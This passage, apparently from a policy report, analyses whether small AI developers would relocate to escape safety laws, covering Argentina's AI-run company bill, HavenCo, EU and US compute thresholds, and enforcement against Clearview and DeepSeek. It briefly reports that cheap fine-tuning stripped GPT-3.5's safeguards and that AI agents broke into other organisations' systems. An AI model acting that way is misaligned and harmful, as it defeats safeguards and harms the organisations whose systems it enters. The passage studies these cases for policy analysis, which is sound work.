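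The Tech Nation survey that Abiri cites gave a much higher figure, 43%, in Britain, which had no equivalent of the AI Act. The questions differed, so the two figures aren't closely comparable. Still, many founders think about leaving even where there is no AI safety law.

In 2025, the research firm Strand Partners surveyed European companies of all kinds for Amazon's cloud business, and about two-thirds said they did not understand their responsibilities under the AI Act. Amazon has an interest in simpler rules, but if the figure is roughly right, most of these companies cannot have worked out that moving would be cheaper than complying.

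Companies' actions in response to the Act look milder than their survey answers. In July 2025 more than 40 large European companies, including the French developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act for two years. Mistral then signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and kept its headquarters in Paris. But Mistral is only one company, and it is heavily funded and markets itself as a European alternative to American suppliers. A start-up without that selling point might have chosen differently.

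Some developers have kept a product out of Europe instead of relocating. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, and Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea. Meta blamed an unpredictable European regulatory environment, but its dispute with regulators at the time was largely about personal data, so it was mostly responding to laws other than safety rules. When a company withholds a model, Europeans lose lawful access to it, whereas a company that relocates and keeps selling to them gives them the product without the protection. Both can happen with open weights, because Europeans can download a copy despite the licence.

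### When moving pays

A company has a financial reason to move away from a safety rule only if

**compliance cost saved > moving cost + profit lost + expected penalty**

The cost of moving includes legal fees, exit taxes and months of disrupted work. The lost profit is what the company would have earned from the customers it gives up. Revenue would overstate this loss, because the company no longer pays to serve those customers. The expected penalty is the chance that a regulator acts, multiplied by what the company would then lose.

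A market-access rule applies to any company that sells in a market, wherever the company is based, so moving abroad does not by itself reduce the cost of compliance. To avoid that cost, a company must either stop selling in the market and lose the profit, or keep selling there illegally and risk the penalty.

An imaginary start-up in Berlin has 30 staff and worldwide sales of €5 million a year, including €2 million from the EU. It keeps 70 cents of each euro of sales after the direct cost of serving customers. In this example, compliance costs €400,000 in the first year, the upper figure that Yew and colleagues give for some systems, and €50,000 in each of the next two. Escaping the rule would save €500,000 over three years, and moving the team abroad would cost €300,000.

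If the start-up also leaves the European market, it loses €4.2 million of profit to save half a million. If it keeps selling without complying, it faces a fine and perhaps an order to withdraw the product. For small companies, the AI Act limits each fine to the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover. For most breaches the percentage is 3%, or €150,000 here. If a withdrawal order also cost the start-up two years of European profit, it would lose another €2.8 million, for a total of €2.95 million. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is €295,000.

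The other example is a group of the same size that publishes its model weights and sells nothing in Europe. Its remaining duties, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, might cost €20,000 over three years. A stricter law might require testing that costs €1 million.

| What the company does | Compliance cost saved | Moving cost | Profit lost | Expected penalty | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
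| Seller moves and leaves the EU market | €500,000 | €300,000 | €4,200,000 | €0 | No |
| Seller moves and keeps selling unlawfully | €500,000 | €300,000 | €0 | €295,000 | No, narrowly |
| Publisher of weights moves to avoid the light duties | €20,000 | €300,000 | €0 | Near zero | No |
| Publisher of weights moves to avoid costly testing | €1,000,000 | €300,000 | €0 | Near zero | Yes |

Apart from the €400,000 and the 3%, these numbers are invented, and the seller's best choice is sensitive to them. If the chance of being caught fell below about 7%, moving and selling unlawfully would pay. For a company that had always been outside the EU, the threshold would be about 17%, because it would have no moving cost. The rule therefore deters a company that started abroad less than one considering a move. The seller also has no need to move if it is willing to give up European customers, since withdrawing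 from the EU market would end most of its duties. This may be why Meta changed a licence instead of relocating.

The publisher has no reason to leave if the duty costs less than €300,000. Above that it does, because it has no European income to lose. The near-zero penalty is based on the assumption that European regulators cannot collect from a group with no staff or money in the Union.

The moving cost can also be negative. If having an American parent company lets a start-up raise €5 million that it could not raise otherwise, the start-up gains by moving even when the safety rules cost it nothing. Most of the moves Draghi counted were probably of this kind.

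### Argentina's offer

Governments can try to make moving more attractive by offering companies lighter regulation. Crypto exchanges have chosen small states for this reason, and biotech firms have gone to Próspera, a special zone in Honduras. In 2026 Argentina made a similar offer to AI companies.

President Javier Milei and the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, set out their plan for AI in Argentina in the Financial Times on 4 June. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026), they promised to keep AI "unregulated" and to create a "non-human corporation", a company operated entirely by AI agents or robots. Milei compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company of 1602, which he credits with introducing limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in. He wants Buenos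 Aires to become for AI what Amsterdam was in the age of sail.

The government had sent the bill to Congress in May to replace the general companies law in force since 1972. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes the reform as having three parts: no regulation of AI itself, the new type of company, and a low corporate tax rate. A non-human corporation could sign contracts and own assets, and would not need human shareholders.

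The bill still requires people, even in its most autonomous format, which copies the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body that runs on rules recorded on a blockchain. According to legal analyses cited by The Next Web, this format must have a human representative to perform any act that requires a person's signature. It must also have a human promoter, who sets it up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer where rules against money laundering apply. A director who configures or supervises an AI system remains answerable for what the system does.

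The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing an accountable human from a company's decisions creates the gap in liability that company law is meant to prevent. He also responded to Milei's comparison by pointing out that the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and later ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

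Milei answered Harari in an official statement, the Oficina del Presidente's *Comunicado Oficial Número 149* (2026). He mainly argued that legal personhood gives victims something to claim against. A company has assets that a court can seize, so if AI-run firms are riskier than others, there is more reason to make them companies. He added that the penalties for wrongdoing by human managers would apply to autonomous firms too, and that an AI that feared bankruptcy as a kind of death might be more careful than a human executive. On the Dutch East India Company, he blamed the state, which had given it armed force and the right to make treaties.

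The argument about assets works only if the company has enough of them. Limited liability means a firm with €10,000 in assets can cause €10 million of damage and pay only €10,000. The promoter's unlimited liability would cover only obligations from the company's formation, which arise before most of the harm an AI system could do. Ordinary companies have the same problem, but their managers can also go to prison. Milei's reply, that an AI would fear bankruptcy more, is a guess about how such systems would behave.

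Senators raised similar doubts when Sturzenegger presented the bill in June. Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) lists their concerns as liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Sturzenegger told them there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, according to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). The bill then stalled until the governing party revived it in committee in August. At a hearing that month, Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, called it "la consagración de la trampa", roughly "cheating made law", according to ANDigital's *Drástica advertencia por la nueva Ley General de Sociedades* (2026). Daniel Bensusán, the committee's vice-president, complained that nobody would answer for harm, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades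 de IA* (2026).

On 19 August the government backed down when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) presents this as a radical change, because the original text let software make administrative decisions without specifying a responsible human. That seems to contradict The Next Web's account, but the two may concern different duties, since someone who signs documents or answers for debts at formation need not be responsible for what the company's software later decides.

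The change may also be smaller than it sounds. Bullrich spoke of physical, human control, but she also said the management body should include at least one suitably competent *persona jurídica*, a legal entity such as another company. If the final text allows that, one company could be the responsible party for another, and a victim would still have to find the people behind both.

The bill was still in the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 20 August, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). In New York in September, Milei repeated the offer of limited liability for AI companies. But he left the companies bill off the agenda for the extraordinary session of Congress he called for December, according to the full agenda in Política Argentina's *Javier Milei oficializó la convocatoria a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026). Congress can deal only with the listed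 subjects in such a session, so it cannot pass the bill this month unless he adds it.

The agenda does include Super RIGI, a separate package of tax, customs and currency incentives. Small developers can't use it because it covers investments above $1 billion, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026).

If the companies bill passed and Quillback moved its parent company to Buenos Aires, it would pay less tax and face no Argentine AI safety duties, but its European duties would stay the same. American chip rules could become harder for it to meet, because the move would weaken its claim to be headquartered in the United States.

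### HavenCo and the limits of a haven

An earlier haven promised its customers much more than Argentina does. HavenCo opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates had occupied Sealand in 1967 and declared it an independent country. HavenCo's founders planned to fill the platform with servers that no government could search. They banned only a few uses, such as child pornography, spam and attacks on other networks.

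According to the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), HavenCo failed mainly as a business, and no navy came to shut it down. The fast connections its founders had promised never arrived, and everything had to come by boat or helicopter. It attracted only about a dozen customers, most of them online casinos, which could get a licence and a better connection from an ordinary small country.

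HavenCo's legal protection was also weak. Britain had extended its territorial waters to twelve miles in 1987, which put Sealand inside them, so HavenCo depended on the British government deciding that a raid wasn't worth the trouble. HavenCo could also protect only its customers' servers. The customers lived on land and had bank accounts and staff there, so a court that could not seize a server could still fine or imprison its owner.

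Grimmelmann also notes that HavenCo's founders wanted to escape other countries' law but needed Sealand's law to protect them from its ruling Bates family. When the two sides fell out, the founders had no independent court to appeal to. The family, which had already refused to allow a film-streaming service that might have brought a copyright fight with Britain, took over the company. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

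Argentina has courts, power stations and 47 million people, so it would not fail for the practical reasons that Sealand did. But a promise to leave AI unregulated is one government's policy, and Argentina elects its next president in 2027. A start-up that paid €300,000 to move there could not be sure the next government would keep the promise.

Publishers of open weights need a haven less than HavenCo's customers did. A casino had to keep its records on a particular machine, which HavenCo offered to protect on Sealand. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the original copy no longer needs protection.

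## Whether safety laws cover small developers at all

A founder weighing Argentina's offer would first need to know which safety duties the move would remove. Most small developers have few such duties, because European and American lawmakers aimed the heaviest ones at much larger companies. The laws identify those companies mainly by how much computing they use to train a model.

### Who the laws cover

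The EU AI Act has two such thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computation its training used. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but raised it because the example models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits.

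Models above only the first threshold carry just the documentation and copyright duties. Safety duties in the strict sense begin above the second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Three American states have set the threshold ten times higher and added a revenue test. *California SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost identical definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

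| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models above 10^23 FLOP that generate language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary, EU representative for foreign providers | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, open-source exemption | Free, openly licensed models without systemic risk | Copyright policy and training-data summary only | Same |
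| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or others the Commission designates | All of the first row, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Same |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP; full duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two tests | Similar, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | January 2027 |
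| Illinois SB 315 | Same two tests | Similar, plus yearly independent audits | Disclosure statement January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought New York's frontier AI act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU amended the AI Act in July through a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of the main changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) alters either compute threshold.

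In all three states, a company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP but earns less than $500 million must still publish a short transparency report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in California and New York, the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large frontier developers. The only provision with much force against a smaller company is California's whistleblower protection, which lets safety staff sue over retaliation. Revenue is also an odd measure of a start-up's size, because a company can raise billions from investors and spend the money on a frontier model without selling anything.

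Other European rules have no size threshold. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers anyone who puts a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such use, so a three-person company with an image generator has to comply. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, also depend on what a system does, though Mayer Brown notes that lawmakers have postponed them until at least December 2027. A small developer is more likely to be bound by these rules than by the frontier laws, but it could not escape them by moving abroad, because they govern access to the EU market.

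### The arithmetic of a training run

The European Commission suggests two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

**training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation**

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a share of its peak speed. The second method calculates training compute from the model's design. For a typical language model, this is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers may use either method, but their estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

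The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, to try both. It reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market. That is 10 billion chip-seconds. In its own worked example the Commission takes the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second and assumes 50% utilisation, which gives

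10^10 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The second method gives a lower figure. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24, which suggests that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. By either method, V3 is far above the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model and between a third and a half of its threshold for systemic risk. V3 used no more than a twentieth of the computing needed for the American laws to apply.

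Arcee, a company about the size of Quillback, released a more recent example, Trinity Large, in early 2026. The model has 400 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token, and Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The second method gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a seventh of the EU's systemic-risk line and about one seventy-fifth of the American one. An estimate from chips and hours would probably be higher, as it was for DeepSeek. The Commission would also count any computing used to generate non-public synthetic training data.

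DeepSeek and Arcee each trained on 2,048 chips. The next table shows how long that many H100s would take to reach each threshold at 50% utilisation, and what they would cost at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

| Line | Time on 2,048 H100 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (EU, general-purpose model) | 27 hours | $0.1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | 114 days | $11 million |
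| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York, Illinois) | About 3 years | $112 million |

Almost any company that trains a commercial language model from scratch will cross the first threshold, and few companies of 30 people could afford to cross the third. A well-funded start-up could reach the second, especially as newer chips do the same work faster. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Quillback's model, at about 10^24, is subject only to the EU's lighter duties.

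### Staying below a line without moving

A developer close to a regulatory threshold can often avoid stricter rules without moving abroad. Yew and colleagues sort avoision of the AI Act, the grey area between evasion and lawful planning, into three tiers. A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or fit into a category with lighter duties. Each tier has precedents outside AI. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that fell outside the definition. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck, which had easier environmental rules.

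The simplest way for a model developer to stay out of scope is to add a sentence to the licence. If the licence clearly excludes distribution and use in the EU, and another company abroad builds the model into a product that it sells in Europe, the European Commission would treat that company as the model's provider. A clause like the one in Tencent's licence may therefore transfer the legal duties to whoever brings the model into the EU.

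The Commission has interpreted the open-source exemption fairly narrowly. A developer loses it if the licence bars commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do above 700 million monthly users. A developer also loses it if people can use the model only on the developer's own paid site. Quillback's weights are also free to download, so its paid service alone should not disqualify it.

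The third tier matters most to small developers, because few of them train models from scratch. They usually download an existing model and train it a little more. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as Arcee used to make Trinity Large. If the company cannot find or estimate how much computing the original used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant EU threshold, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

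A company that passes the test has to document only what it changed, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the company takes on the safety duties too. The Commission expects few companies to pass the test at present. Its spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many European businesses modify existing models and that small changes should not bring the full set of obligations.

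A modification that takes little computing can remove a model's safeguards, although the one-third test is based on the assumption that such modifications change little. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A company that did the same to an open-weight model would have no duties as a provider under the test.

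The American definitions seem to lead to a similar result. They count the computing used for later fine-tuning together with that used for the original training run, but a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model would probably not qualify.

Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, is another way to gain ability with little computing. The European Commission counts the computing used to generate the examples, if they are not public, but not the computing that went into the stronger model. In early 2025, a team including Stanford researchers made a model called s1 by fine-tuning Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions, with reasoning generated by one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips,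 or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the Commission's formula. The one-third threshold for that Qwen model would be around 10^24, nearly 100,000 times as much. The team reported that s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%, though Qwen was already strong at mathematics before the fine-tuning.

An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments dropped that clause. The clause would not have covered s1 anyway, because training s1 took about seven chip-hours, or $14 at DeepSeek's hourly price.

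Splitting the work between companies is less effective. All three states count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a large developer cannot avoid the $500 million test by putting its frontier model in a subsidiary with no sales. An investor that has paid for most of a start-up's computing but doesn't control the company is not an affiliate. New York and Illinois, unlike California, also define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which would probably cover two firms that each did half of a training run. In the EU, a company that hires a contractor to develop a model and releases it under its own name is the provider. Anyone who merges existing models must add up the computing used to make all of them.

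The EU's 30% margin for error leaves a little more room. A developer whose training run used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.5 × 10^24 and stay within the margin, provided that was its honest best estimate.

A firm that cuts a planned training run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations to avoid the safety duties is a fair example of avoision, because the cut defeats the purpose of the law. The term does not fit a start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model because it can afford nothing else, since the Commission deliberately chose not to apply those duties to small modifications.

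### Whether the lines are in the right place

The California legislature explained in SB 53's opening findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The largest training runs have usually been the first to produce new abilities, including dangerous ones, so a regulator with limited time should start there. Testing costs are also a far heavier burden for a company of Arcee's size than for OpenAI.

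Regulators have very limited time. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If every model above 10^23 FLOP needed a safety evaluation, they would have to divide their time among a great many models, most of them far behind the best. A compute threshold also lets developers work out before training starts whether the law will apply.

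The main objection is that developers keep learning to get more ability from the same amount of computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, what takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years and 10^24, roughly the size of Arcee's run, in about four and a half. A dangerous ability that first appears in a model covered by the American laws could then appear in one that no safety law covers. The estimate used data up to 2023 and measured how well models predict text, so it is only a rough guide to how fast dangerous skills spread.

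Comparisons of finished models suggest a shorter delay. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In August 2025 it had found that models small enough to run on a single gaming chip matched the leading models of six to twelve months before. Benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models, because developers can tune these models to do well on the tests. Large companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek made most of the leading open-weight models, so the three-month gap does not show what a developer with 30 people can train. But such a developer can download these models and, under the one-third test, modify them a great deal before it has any duties of its own.

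A reasonable argument for the thresholds is that if large developers must report a new danger, governments learn of it before small developers can reproduce it. The benefit depends on governments using that time well, and based on Epoch AI's figures, they might have less than a year.

The EU's Act links systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced models", which the European Commission does not treat as a fixed level. As the best models improve, an older or smaller model can fall out of the category without becoming any safer. A developer that crosses the 10^25 line can already ask the Commission to release it from the safety duties by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the line, according to Bertuzzi. It would have to rise if the aim is to keep the law focused on the leading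 companies, but fall if the aim is to keep covering models above a fixed level of danger.

The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. A small developer could therefore become subject to the full set of safety duties without training a larger model, though someone would first have to notice its model.

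The three American states have no equivalent power. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may need a new law. For now, the state relies on a yearly review by its Department of Technology, which must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Both considerations favour a compute threshold over a test of dangerous abilities, which nobody can run until the model exists.

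## Whether a country can enforce its rules on a developer with no presence there

Quillback is far too small for the EU's safety duties, but it must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. If it published neither, the European Commission would have to act against a company whose offices, staff and money are all outside the EU. The Commission has had the legal power to do so only since August 2026. European privacy regulators have been trying to enforce their rules on companies with no presence in the EU for longer, and have had much more success with those that want European users than with those that don't.

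### How the AI Act applies abroad

Article 2 of the AI Act binds Quillback because its model is on the EU market. The article also covers companies abroad when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. According to Recital 22, an explanatory note at the front of the Act, lawmakers included this clause because they feared that a European company would send data to a contractor abroad, which would run a high-risk system on it and return the results, so that the system itself never entered the EU. The recital limits the clause to output that the foreign company intends for use in the EU. The clause matters most for systems such as software that ranks job applicants.

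A foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative, who checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. A representative who concludes that the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the regulator a local contact and sometimes an early warning, but no one local to fine, because the Act's article on fines for general-purpose models applies only to the provider.

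The open-source exemption saves volunteers and small groups the cost of a representative, but it also leaves the AI Office without a local contact for the developers whose products are hardest to withdraw.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Commission can use in turn. It can demand documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself through an API or the source code. If it then finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can tell the provider to fix the problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

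Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rule that gives small companies the lower of two limits, as in the example of the Berlin start-up, applies to the Act's fines for AI systems but not to those for general-purpose models. In theory, Quillback could therefore face a €15 million fine, though the Act also requires fines to be proportionate. Christoph gives a lower limit, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing to supply information, but Article 101 sets the same limit for a refusal as for other breaches.

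Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, warned in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* that a US address does not put a lab outside the regulator's reach. This is true legally, but in practice it applies most to companies with large European sales to protect, such as OpenAI.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

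The European Commission did not name the companies that received its requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the choice in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received copyright questions because they had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal inquiries. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

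The copyright questions matter more for small developers. Without the companies' names, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission wrote to any company of Quillback's size, or whether those with no European office replied.

In October Virkkunen said the AI Office had also sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. The office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Even a company that wants European customers can be slow to cooperate. The Next Web reports that the EU spent months asking for access to Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, before the company agreed in June.

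The AI Office has few people for this work. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan describes a unit of 36 that evaluates models, so the 40 probably include some of them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, including DeepSeek. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

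Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of gaining its powers. It issued its first fine, against X, in December 2025, two years after opening that case. X has offices and advertisers in Europe. Fining an AI developer with no presence there could take at least as long, and the Commission would then have to collect the money.

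### Clearview AI

European data protection regulators have tried to collect fines from a company with no presence in Europe. Clearview AI, a small New York firm, copied photographs of faces from social media and other websites, converted each face into a string of numbers, and sold police forces a search engine that finds other pictures of the same person. The Dutch regulator said the collection held more than 30 billion photographs, including some of Europeans.

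The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies abroad in much the same way as the AI Act. It covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU and normally requires them to appoint a representative there. Clearview argued that the law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU. Regulators in four EU countries fined it anyway, as did the regulator in Britain, which had kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

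| Regulator | Announced | Fine | Clearview's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Did not pay |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Appealed |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Did not pay |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision | Did not pay |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches | Did not pay; called the decision unenforceable |

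In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa wrote in April 2026 that Clearview's fines totaled about €100 million and that the company had refused to pay them or delete Europeans' data.

To collect a fine, a regulator needs assets it can seize, and Clearview keeps its money in the United States. American courts do not normally enforce other countries' fines. The Supreme Court stated this principle in 1825, and state laws on recognising foreign judgments still exclude fines and penalties. They do cover ordinary money judgments, so a European court's award of damages to a private person would have a better chance of being enforced.

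Clearview fought only the British fine in court. In October 2023 a first-instance tribunal accepted that the company's service involved monitoring people in Britain but cancelled the fine. Clearview's customers were by then police and security agencies outside Britain and their contractors, and the tribunal held that data protection law did not extend to the acts of foreign governments. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that a private company cannot use that exclusion just because it sells to governments, and that Clearview was itself monitoring people when it gathered and sorted their pictures for later searches. It sent the rest of the appeal back to the lower tribunal. By then the British regulator had taken more than three years to establish that it had jurisdiction and still had not collected any money.

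Regulators and campaigners have since considered pursuing the people who run Clearview. The Dutch regulator said it was investigating whether the company's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe, and Quillback's founders might take that threat more seriously than a fine.

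Clearview did change its business when American law required it. In 2022 it settled a case under the Illinois biometric privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a second settlement, which gives people whose faces are in the database a 23% share of the company's value because it did not have the cash to pay them. Clearview is based in neither Illinois nor Italy, but New York, where its assets are, enforces Illinois judgments and does not enforce Italian fines.

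### DeepSeek in Italy

The Chinese company DeepSeek had much more to lose in Europe than Clearview did. Its chatbot reached the top of the app charts in January 2025, and Italy's data protection authority asked what personal data the service collected and where it stored them. The two companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January. The next day the authority called the companies' answer completely insufficient, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. People who had already installed the app could still use it, and the website still worked.

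DeepSeek's legal argument was weak, because the GDPR covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU. The company also stopped acting on that argument. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that its answers could be false. This time the company negotiated, and the authority closed the case at the turn of the year after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer warnings in Italian.

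The same thing had happened faster in South Korea. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 on the recommendation of the Korean privacy regulator. The company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, appointed a local agent and revised its privacy policy, and its app returned to the stores in April. The case fits well with Anu Bradford's theory that companies obey rules to keep a valuable market, even though DeepSeek had no office in South Korea.

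DeepSeek has been less cooperative over its published weights. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, an academic group, lists it among the Chinese developers for which the lab could find no training-data summary. A regulator can threaten to have the app removed from app stores, but DeepSeek has already given the weights away and earns nothing directly when a European downloads them.

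### How many models meet the disclosure duties

The AI Accountability Lab searched for these summaries in the week after enforcement began. It found 39 and thought that another 20 were missing, not counting older models whose developers have until August 2027 to publish them. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which it found one. It found none for recent models from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei.

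Distance from Europe can't fully explain the gap. Huawei and Xiaomi sell phones and other equipment across Europe, and Alibaba runs data centres there, so the Commission could fine all three and collect the money. If they publish their summaries after the first fines, the gap will have had more to do with slow enforcement than with developers being out of reach. A European office doesn't guarantee good disclosure either. OpenAI had published a summary for one version of GPT-5.6 but not for another, and most of the 38 summaries the lab assessed earned a C for transparency.

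Cerqueira Da Costa reports that 88% of Chinese open models are accessible in the EU and 97% have permissive licences, but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. The article doesn't name the study behind these figures, so they are best treated as rough. The models' wide availability is unsurprising, since a developer that posts its weights on a public site has to take an extra step to keep Europeans out.

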